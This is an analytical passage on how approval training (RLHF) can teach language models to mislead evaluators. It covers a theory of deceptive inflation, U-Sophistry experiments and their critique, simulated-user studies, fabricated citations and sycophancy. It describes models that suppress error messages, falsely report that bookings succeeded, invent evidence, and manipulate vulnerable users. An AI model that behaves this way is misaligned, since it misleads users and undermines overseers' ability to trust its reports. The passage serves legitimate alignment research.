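This result does not depend on $p$, the chance of success. If the user deducts one point for hiding a failure ($r = 1$), suppression scores better on average unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. That is a lot of suspicion to expect. The threshold is high because an admitted failure already scores −4, and a hidden failure scores only one point less even when the evaluator is certain of it. Silence is therefore the better choice whenever the evaluator sees a real chance that the agent just skipped the job. For the threshold to fall to 10%, the user would have to deduct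 45 points for hiding.

With $p = 0.5$, $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the agent's three options come out as follows:

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value $J$ | Apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ | $\overline{E}^+$ | $\overline{E}^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Attempt it openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt it with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

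The open attempt is best, but training selects the suppressed one, which is deceptive inflation by the definition above. The evaluator rewards the silent log even though they think there is an even chance that it hides a failure.

The agent that said "done" after a failed setup script doesn't quite fit the model, because Lang and colleagues leave out systems that report their results to people. In their model, observations depend only on the state of the computer. But it seems harmless to count the agent's final message as part of that state. The two cases then have the same structure, with "done" in place of the silent log.

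### More suspicion and its costs

Making the evaluator more suspicious works in the example above, where suspicion over 83% leads the agent to make an open attempt, but no level of suspicion will teach the agent to skip CUDA when it should. It should skip CUDA when the installation's chance of success, $p$, is below one in three, because an open attempt is then worth $15p - 4$ points on average, less than the 1 point for stopping. Skipping always leaves a silent log. A suppressed attempt leaves the same silent log when it fails and a success message when it works, so it always looks better to the evaluator than skipping. If the evaluator's suspicion is below the threshold, the agent makes a suppressed attempt. If it is above the threshold, the agent makes an open attempt to show that it isn't hiding anything, even though stopping would be better. With a 10% chance of success, that open attempt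 is worth 3.5 points less on average than stopping.

Changing how evaluators answer comparisons doesn't always help either. Lang and colleagues give a small example in which the best action usually looks the same as a worse one but occasionally misfires and produces a result that looks different. If evaluators favour the shared appearance, training picks the worse action, because it produces that appearance every time. If they don't, training picks a third action. No consistent set of answers can therefore steer the agent to the best action.

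Accurate beliefs would solve the problem, at least on average. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$, even if the evaluator sees nothing, because they can work out the policy's average result from first principles. In practice the policy keeps changing during training, partly in response to what the evaluator believes, so the belief has to remain true after the training it causes. In the interview with Emmons, Filan points out that an evaluator who expects very little deception will get some, while one who expects a lot will get honest agents that waste effort on proving their honesty.

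In the first version of the installation example, near-certain suspicion is stable in this sense. The agent learns to report openly, so silent logs stop appearing and the evaluator sees nothing that would contradict or confirm its suspicion. If the evaluator became less suspicious after a long run of candid reports, further training would start to reward suppression again.

Lang's second example reverses the meaning of a silent log. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work, using a command that prints a message only if it fails. A silent log now means that the agent either succeeded or never tried. If success and failure are equally likely but the evaluator is 90% confident that silence means success, training selects an agent that never tries. This agent hides no error and makes no false statement, but the evaluator assumes the work got done, so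 the example models letting a false belief stand. The evaluator overestimates the result by 4.5 points, three times as much as in the CUDA case. If the evaluator is only 10% confident, training selects an agent that produces a verbose log, which the user would rather not read.

### Telling the algorithm what the evaluator can see

The problem arises partly because the algorithm wrongly treats the evaluator as having seen everything. Lang and colleagues tested what happens when the algorithm is given exact information about what the evaluator sees and believes. They simulated the evaluator's choices, fitted reward models to them with and without this information, and computed the best policy for each reward model, with $r = 1$ throughout.

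| Setting | Standard RLHF | With the evaluator's belief modelled |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Attempts it openly | Skips it (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust in silence | Skips it | Installs it normally (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust in silence | Installs it with a verbose log | Installs it normally (best) |

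Standard RLHF got all four wrong, and the corrected version got three right. In each setting, all ten training runs produced the same policy. The evaluator was simulated, so these results confirm the algebra but don't show how real people judge logs.

The first row is worrying because the algorithm had exact information about the evaluator's beliefs and still learned to suppress errors, with the same overestimate of 1.5 points. This happens because a successful installation prints the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks both kinds are equally likely, a reward model that assigns 10 points to each predicts exactly the same choices as one that assigns 9 to success without suppression and 11 to success with it. No amount of feedback could distinguish the two models.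 But the second model scores an attempt with suppression higher than one without, and in this setting any shift of more than half a point is enough to make suppression score higher.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the *ambiguity*. A return function $\tilde{G}$ fits the feedback perfectly whenever

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}.$$

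Here $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is an error that meets two conditions. It averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible log ($\ker \mathbf{B}$), and it is a sum of rewards for individual states ($\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$). In the NumPy example, only $G' = 0$ meets both conditions, so the feedback determines the true return. In the CUDA example, some nonzero errors also meet them. The second row of the table has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck. They also construct a case in which a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

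Emmons describes a second form of the problem, in which skipping the job and hiding a failure leave the same log, so the feedback doesn't reveal which the user minds more. Suppose instead that the evaluator can see whether the agent tried, but not whether it succeeded, and thinks that 10% of attempts fail. Feedback on attempts then mixes success and failure in known proportions, while feedback on skipped jobs includes neither. With enough different mixtures, the algorithm can solve for the value of each outcome. An evaluator can therefore sometimes teach an agent about outcomes the evaluator never sees, as long as the evaluator's uncertainty varies enough from one log to the next.

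This model assumes that someone can write down what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong belief model gives only a slightly wrong return. But no one holds a probability for every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace those probabilities with beliefs about features, such as how correct a proof is or whether an installation worked. The evaluator's score is then the sum of each feature's believed strength times how much the evaluator values it.

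This also extends the theory to people who see everything but understand too little of it. A mathematician's assistant, for example, can read every line of a proof and still be wrong about whether it holds. As before, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations. Lang and Forré also show that the belief model needn't be exact, provided it is flexible enough to represent everything the true one could. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks but haven't tried it. Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about the whole approach, because hand-specified belief models don't carry over to agents working in free-form language.

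### When overrating becomes inflation

The theory defines precisely what it means for an agent to look better than it is, and this doesn't automatically count as deception. An agent can do the best possible work and still get more credit than it deserves. Suppose the four outcomes in an example from Lang and colleagues are worth 10, 6, 2 and 0 points. The top two look alike to the evaluator, and so do the bottom two. An agent that aims for the 10 nearly always ends up with the 0, so the right choice is to aim for the 6. An evaluator who sees that the result was one of the top two, and thinks them equally likely, values it at 8, which overrates the agent by 2 points. An evaluator can also underrate a poor choice.

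Neglect can also occur without inflation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) borrows a model from the economics of employment in which an agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. As long as the evaluation has any influence on the agent, the uncovered aspects get too little effort. The model does not include beliefs, so it can't distinguish a user who knows that the documentation is thin from one who thinks it is thorough. There is a proxy failure in both cases, but only the second user has the wrong impression of the documentation.

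A policy therefore shows deceptive inflation only if its overestimation, $\overline{E}^+$, and its apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, both exceed those of the reference policy. Lang and colleagues based this on the 2023 survey by Park and colleagues, which defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than truth. Higher overestimation corresponds to the false belief, and higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ to the outcome. Deceptive inflation does not require intention, and Emmons says that this was deliberate. It describes behaviour that a system could learn by trial and error, without any model of the evaluator's mind.

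Whether an agent meets the definition therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the agent. Emmons imagines a robot that opens the refrigerator door and an observer who somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The robot itself has done nothing wrong. Emmons answers that training wouldn't favor opening the door unless doing so earned approval, and that the definition fits best when the policy was produced by optimization. This is sensible, but the formal definition doesn't include any condition on where the policy came from.

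The choice of reference policy matters even more. A clumsier agent than the error-suppressing one in the installation example might try to install CUDA before the drivers, always fail, and always hide it. The evaluator overestimates this agent by 3 points and the error-suppressing agent by only 1.5, so the error-suppressing agent shows no inflation relative to the clumsy one. Using the best policy as the reference avoids such easy comparisons, but no developer has that policy, and there may be more than one. If the user minds hidden failures no more than open ones ($r = 0$), the open attempt and the suppressed attempt are both optimal when $p = 0.5$. The suppressed attempt then counts as deceptive if the open attempt is the reference, but not if the suppressed attempt is.

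Filan raises a different worry about the ideal reference. The best possible agent might also be excellent at explaining its work, which would make an ordinary agent count as deceptive for explaining less. Emmons and the other authors had considered letting people choose their own reference, but decided against it because the choice changed the meaning of the definition too much. A weaker reference also breaks the theorem, because the proof requires the trained policy to be truly worse than the one it replaces. If the reference is an untrained model, a trained model might do far better work but have that work overestimated slightly more, and so meet both conditions for deceptive inflation.

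The definition's biggest gap is that it requires more overestimation and a higher score, but doesn't require the overestimation to have caused the higher score. Suppose one agent works silently, and its jobs are worth 10 points but look worth 4. A second agent's jobs are worth 8 points. It documents them thoroughly, but one ambiguous line in its notes leads the evaluator to overrate them by 0.1 points, so it scores 8.1. Both conditions hold, so this counts as deceptive inflation (and as overjustification), although the ambiguous line accounts for only 0.1 points of the second agent's 4.1-point lead.

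One test that would separate the cases is to correct the evaluator's overestimates, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the policy still wins. The error-suppressing agent drops from 4.5 to 3.0 and loses to the open attempt, so it had won because of the false impression. The well-documented agent drops to 8.0 and still wins easily. This test is close to the requirement for passive deception, that the false belief earned more than a true one would have.

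Even so, a behaviour can satisfy both the definition and the test by accident. An administrator might copy an installation command from a forum without noticing that it discards error messages. The resulting script has exactly the same numbers as the trained agent, but it is just a mistake, because no one selected the command for the score it would get. We can tell the two apart only by looking at how the behaviour became common.

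Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply that missing piece. Their reference is the model as it was before preference training. They assume a standard form of RLHF that maximizes reward $r$ while penalizing the model for moving too far from where it started, and they show that the change in how often any behaviour occurs is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}.$$

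Here $g$ is 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, $\beta$ is the strength of the training, $Z$ is a positive constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and the covariance is taken over the original model's answers. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with exponentiated reward among those answers.

The formula was applied to agreement with users' false beliefs, but it works equally well for hidden errors. Suppose a model hides the error in 10% of failed jobs, and a hidden error scores one point more than an admitted one. Training with $\beta = 1$ raises the rate to 23%, and $\beta = 3$ raises it to 69%. If the original model never hides errors, the rate stays at zero however large the reward. Strong training can also make a behaviour more common when it scores lower on average, if a few instances of it score extremely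 well.

Concealment can covary with reward without causing it. Reports that leave out errors also tend to be shorter, so if evaluators like short reports, concealment will spread along with brevity. Shapira and colleagues reduce this problem for sycophancy by tracing the reward to a bias in the raters' preferences, and by not counting mistakes that the model would make without any hint of the user's opinion. They also use the model before training as their reference, rather than the optimal policy, which no one can run. This lets developers ask the model the same questions before and after training and see what changed.

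## Experiments on whether approval training teaches models to mislead

The theory predicts that approval training will favour a false impression whenever it scores better than the truth, but not how often this happens with real models and people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

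"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" tests for unintended sophistry ("U-Sophistry"), in which a model gets better at convincing evaluators without getting more correct, even though its developers did not intend this. Most earlier studies made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training it to write insecure code whenever a trigger appeared, so they could not show whether ordinary training would have a similar effect.

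### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage carefully.

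The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They earned more for correct judgments. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round.

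For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This crude reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

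| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. The paper's headline figures, 24.1% and 18.3%, are percentage-point increases in the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct after training. Both are relative increases of about 60%. Evaluators who were unsure were counted as disagreeing with the model, so being unsure about a right answer counted as an error. This is why the error rate on a question with two answers could exceed the 50% expected from guessing and reach 58.5%.

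The evaluators do not seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness then improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the effect.

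The evaluators' comments show how the trained models persuaded them. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. Before approval training, the model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched answers partway through its argument.

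On the programming task, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first. One program from the trained model passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier version's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, but the evaluator caught its mistake. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

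Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to predict anything about the evaluators, is that they wrote easy tests, so training favored programs that pass easy tests. The outcome still fits the formal account of deceptive inflation, since approval and overestimation both rose compared with the untrained version. Lang and colleagues describe the study as the work most closely related to theirs.

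### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and the published code, planning to extend the work by using feedback from AI systems instead of people. They describe the rerun in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, from the blogpost track of the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. At first they got much the same result, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published model from before RLHF answered B 88.5% of the time.

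A possible explanation is in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before the model being trained could read it. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could score how convincing the argument sounded but could not check it against the story. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and doing so would have done little to increase its reward.

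The critique faults the original paper for not mentioning any of this. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues omit the passage from their list of the reward model's inputs, but they also omit it from the trained model's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. The original model, Llama 2, could take in only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also revised the prompts and required the model to reason before choosing an answer. With these changes, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. Reward rose along with accuracy, and the reward hacking disappeared.

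This is strong evidence against the original result, but in only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and people might find those errors more convincing than before. They also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward, which had produced the 24.1-point rise. They see no reason why that reward would avoid the problem, since its reward model had not seen the stories either.

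For the programming task, the critics inspected the code and ran some small checks. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, reports that the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is therefore the part of the original study that the critique weakens least.

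### Hacking that vanished with the texts still cut

To test how much the full stories mattered, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but went back to shortened stories for the trained model and no story for the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return, so the newer model, the revised prompts or the two together had been enough to remove it. The researchers did not test these separately, partly because each run with full stories occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it disappears with a change of model or a modest change in prompts.

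The ablation also weakens their summary's claim that the hacking was due "entirely" to the missing text, because the hacking vanished while the text was still missing. The missing text was therefore not sufficient to cause the hacking, though it may have been necessary.

The revised prompts may affect the result, because they describe a checker that marks which quotations match the story word for word and tell the reward model to distrust the rest. With such a checker, invented quotations would stop earning reward even if the reward model never read the story. This would be a sensible safeguard for a developer to add, but it makes the ablation a poor test of what happens when a grader can't verify anything.

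The ablation may have eliminated reward hacking without eliminating unintended sophistry. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, but unintended sophistry requires only that the model become more convincing without becoming more correct. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance does not meet their definition of hacking, but it could still be learning sophistry. It would take a human study to determine whether it is.

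### The authors' reply and the word "unintended"

The LessWrong version includes a reply by the original authors, who say that flawed supervision was part of the design. People with limited time cannot check a long article, and a reward model that is not given the article stands in for them. The authors add that popular training software commonly cuts texts short and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. They did not tell the model to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. They describe the work as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers have given a fault in order to study it. They write that "intentionality is a spectrum" and stand by their claim to have shown unintended sophistry.

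The point about supervision is partly fair, because real evaluators do skip the reading. But the evaluators in the study could look things up in the passage, while the reward model had no access to it. Evaluators' lack of time also doesn't explain why the model answering the question was given so little of the story. A developer who wanted correct answers would have good reason to supply more of it.

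A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that the original paper did not describe its work as a model organism. The paper contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with an earlier study whose rewards were "designed to be hacked", and the commenter found that later papers cited the original paper as a natural example.

"Unintended" had been used to mean both that nobody aimed at the behaviour and that ordinary training produces it. Neither side seriously doubts that Wen and colleagues did not aim at it, but the missing text casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces it, which is what most readers wanted to know. If the missing text was a bug, the result was literally unintended, but the experiment shows the effect of faulty training rather than standard training. If it was a design choice, the researchers knowingly built a setting that favoured persuasion over accuracy, and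 the result is closer to the deliberate kind they had set out to avoid.

It may be more useful to ask whether the model could have earned the same reward by being right. On the reading task, it usually lacked the information to answer correctly. But a convincing argument for the right answer would presumably have scored about as well as one for the wrong answer, so training rewarded persuasion regardless of truth. That resembles Frankfurt's "bullshit" more than passive deception, which requires the false belief to earn more reward than a true one would have.

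However, training did favour giving evaluators a false impression on the narrower point of what evidence the model had. An argument admitting that the available part of the story did not settle the question would probably have scored worse than a confident but invented one.

### Training on feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. In an earlier study of that problem, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained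 the model on the ones with especially good or bad ratings.

In one setting, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, and within a few rounds the model told them that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

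This is close to the case of the agent that reported "done" after its script failed, and it fits passive deception better than the reading task does. The model could have given a true report, but that report scored worse than the false one.

Three other settings covered emotional support, advice about risky behaviour, and politics. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political opinions. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in another model family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

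Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tried making only 2% of the users in the emotional-support setting vulnerable in this way. The trained model identified these users from background details, even when the details didn't state that someone was gullible, and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. Paid annotators offer some protection against such targeting. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share, whereas a conversation with a user reveals a good deal about that user.

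Targeting also makes the failure hard to detect. If a model misbehaves with only one user in fifty, its average behavior across all users hardly changes, and a standard test may not include any vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues tested the model trained with 2% vulnerable users on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and its scores did not differ from the original model's.

Two remedies had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even at 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the emotional-support setting, though it improved the benchmark scores. The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings, which was to talk users out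 of booking at all.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user for their own good. The researchers don't take these statements as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces an answer. They had not used a scratchpad in training, so they suspect that the justifications the model gave to users had spread to its reasoning.

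The study's weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, used prompts to determine how the users would react, and concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. They call their models "model organisms", so the dispute over "unintended" doesn't arise in the same form. The study shows that a small share of exploitable feedback can be enough to teach a model to mislead, but it doesn't measure how large that share is in practice. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which also used feedback from users, later showed that the concern extends beyond simulations.

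### Invented citations in released models

Researchers can avoid the problem of artificial training setups by studying models that developers have already released. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines invented references in such models. A fake citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it, so a reward for well-sourced answers could favour inventing sources. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, recording the predictions and planned analysis before querying any model.

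Some developers publish copies of a model from several stages of its training. Naboulsi took three such families and tested each at four stages:

- the base model, which has only learned to predict text;
- the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers;
- the model after training on preferences;
- the final release.

The 900 questions covered law, medicine and academic research. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure sources, and a third had no genuine source. Each model answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web access checked the ones the software could not confirm.

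On questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases. Most of this increase was present after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference training, and they did not rise further in the final release. Imitating answers that cite sources may be enough to make models fabricate citations, and approval training may then make them do it more often.

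The base models are also a misleading baseline for invented citations, because they rarely cited anything and so had few chances to invent one. In one family, only 5% of the base model's answers included a citation, compared with 76% of the final release's.

Fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known sources as for obscure ones. Naboulsi had predicted the steepest rise for obscure sources, where a model is unlikely to remember the reference but an evaluator would expect one. With the original 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi then added three models, which raised that chance to 83%, and the prediction failed again.

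The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate in models trained past the base stage from 34% to 74% (57% under the scoring method Naboulsi originally registered). Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%, so length does not explain most of the effect. In the three original base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, mainly because they mostly stopped citing. A fourth base model, added later, behaved like the trained models, and it is unclear why.

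In another experiment, Naboulsi tested what a careless evaluator would reward by training a simple preference model on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the names looked plausible, without information on whether the sources existed. The preference model preferred the final release to the base model in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. A grader like this rewards more citations rather than more convincing ones.

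Reward hacking could explain these results, but so could plain obedience, since a model that follows instructions and cannot check sources will invent some when asked for them. Naboulsi makes no claim about deception and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the study did not change the reward during training. The exact percentages are uncertain, and less reliable than the differences between conditions, because the automated judge made errors. In a blind check against one person's labels, it caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

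### Why a probe for deliberate sophistry failed

A model's internal activity might reveal that it is misleading people even when they can't tell. Earlier researchers had built a probe to catch a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. They recorded the model's activity on a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the two recordings to rate its programs. The probe scored 99.3% at separating flawed programs from sound ones, on a scale where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own programming model and found it little better than chance.

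They did not test why, but suggested that deliberate and unintended sophistry may differ internally. One plausible explanation is that the sleeper agent was trained to behave one way with the trigger and another way without it, so something inside the model has to register whether the trigger is present. A probe can pick up that difference without detecting anything about honesty. The model trained on easy tests has no such trigger. It writes programs that tend to pass easy tests, and some of them happen to be wrong. Its internal activity may be much the same whether a program is right or wrong, especially if it can't tell which programs are wrong.

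The probe may also have measured the wrong signal. Naboulsi trained a probe on the activity of an 8-billion-parameter model, using about 4,000 true and false statements on general subjects. The probe scored 95% on similar statements but 43% on whether the model's citations were real, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on citations themselves scored 89% on citations from new questions, so the model's activity contained information that distinguished real citations from fabricated ones, which the general probe did not detect. The model may never use that information, so this doesn't show that it knew its citations were fake.

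The same could be true of the programming model. The natural test is to train a probe on its own correct and incorrect programs, which requires someone to label the incorrect ones first. Researchers can do that with a benchmark that has reliable answers, but they can't label failures that nobody has noticed.

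## Whether a sycophantic model withholds a truth it has

Sycophancy is one failure that researchers can label in advance. They take a question with a known answer, add a user's mistaken opinion, and see whether the model agrees. If the model answers correctly without the opinion and wrongly with it, it seems to have known the right answer and told the user what they wanted to hear. But it could also have switched because it took the opinion as evidence, or because it never had a firm answer.

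Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user admitted to being unsure. When users challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

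"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also looks for a cause in human feedback. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness helped too. In another test, people and preference models (also called reward models) compared well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistake with answers that corrected it. Both tended to prefer the correct answer but sometimes chose the sycophantic one.

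How often people reward agreement with a mistake seems to depend on who is judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports separate results for moral and interpersonal claims that its automated grader labelled invalid. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, the more validating answer to such claims won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In a dataset with annotators from five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won.

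These results show what people reward, but not what a model represents when it agrees. One test by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to showing that. They chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis of each in a prompt that named the wrong poet. The assistants frequently repeated the error, for instance attributing John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. Like the agent's frank answer about its failed script, this shows only that the information was available.

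### Three hypotheses

Under the *withholding* hypothesis, the model represents the right answer while giving the wrong one. This is deception under the definition based on a contradiction inside the system, at least if the right answer helps shape the reply. To show intention, researchers would also need evidence that the model agrees in order to affect what the user believes.

On the *updating* hypothesis, the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and changes its assessment. Its reply then matches its assessment, so the model is gullible rather than lying. The user can still be misled, because someone who asks for a second opinion will probably take "yes, that's right" as independent confirmation, when the model agrees only because of what they said. Tarsney's audience-based definition could therefore count the reply as deceptive.

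On the *no-assessment* hypothesis, the model agrees without having assessed whether the claim is true. It may lack the answer, or the task may not have led it to check. The poems fit this hypothesis well because the user asked for an analysis, not the poet's name. The model then has no truth to withhold, so its reply is closer to what Frankfurt calls "bullshit" than to a lie.

Any of these could also be passive deception, depending on what training rewarded. But they predict different results when researchers change the question.

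| Test | Withholding | Updating | No assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Right answer | Right answer, perhaps with some doubt | Often wrong or inconsistent, unless the question prompts a check |
| User states a mistaken view | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| A third party holds the same view | Mostly right | Wrong more often if the source seems reliable | Wrong if the model copies any suggestion |
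| The user cannot see the reply | Right answer | Still wrong | Still wrong |
| Internal activations | Right answer persists and affects the reply | Assessment moves towards the user's answer | No stable assessment |

A single right answer to the neutral question may be a lucky guess. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses five randomly varied answers to each question to establish a "default belief", and discards questions where the model's answer disagrees with the facts. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) gives models a third option, "Uncertain", and counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from uncertain to wrong. Only in the first case had the model already given the right answer.

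### Changing who holds the opinion

Switching answers because someone disagrees can be reasonable, but it becomes a fault when the model gives the user's word more weight than it deserves. Suppose a model gives option A a 70% chance of being right and option B 20%. A user who is right 60% of the time on such questions says B, and their errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The user is 4.5 times as likely to say B if B is right as if A is right, so the odds of B against A rise from 2:7 to 9:7, and the model should switch. If the model had started with 95% for A and 3% for B, the odds would reach only about 1:7, and it should keep its answer.

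*BASIL* (2025) applies this idea by comparing a model's stated probabilities under three prompts: one with no opinion, one with an unnamed third party's opinion, and one with the user's opinion. The difference between the last two shows the added effect of the opinion being the user's.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models four-option exam questions. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the models agreed on 63.7% of questions on average. They agreed more, by an average of 13.6%, when an expert user said "I believe" than when the prompt described an expert and said "they believe". Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made little difference, at most 4.4% for any model, so if the models were treating the user's opinion as evidence, they weighed it badly.

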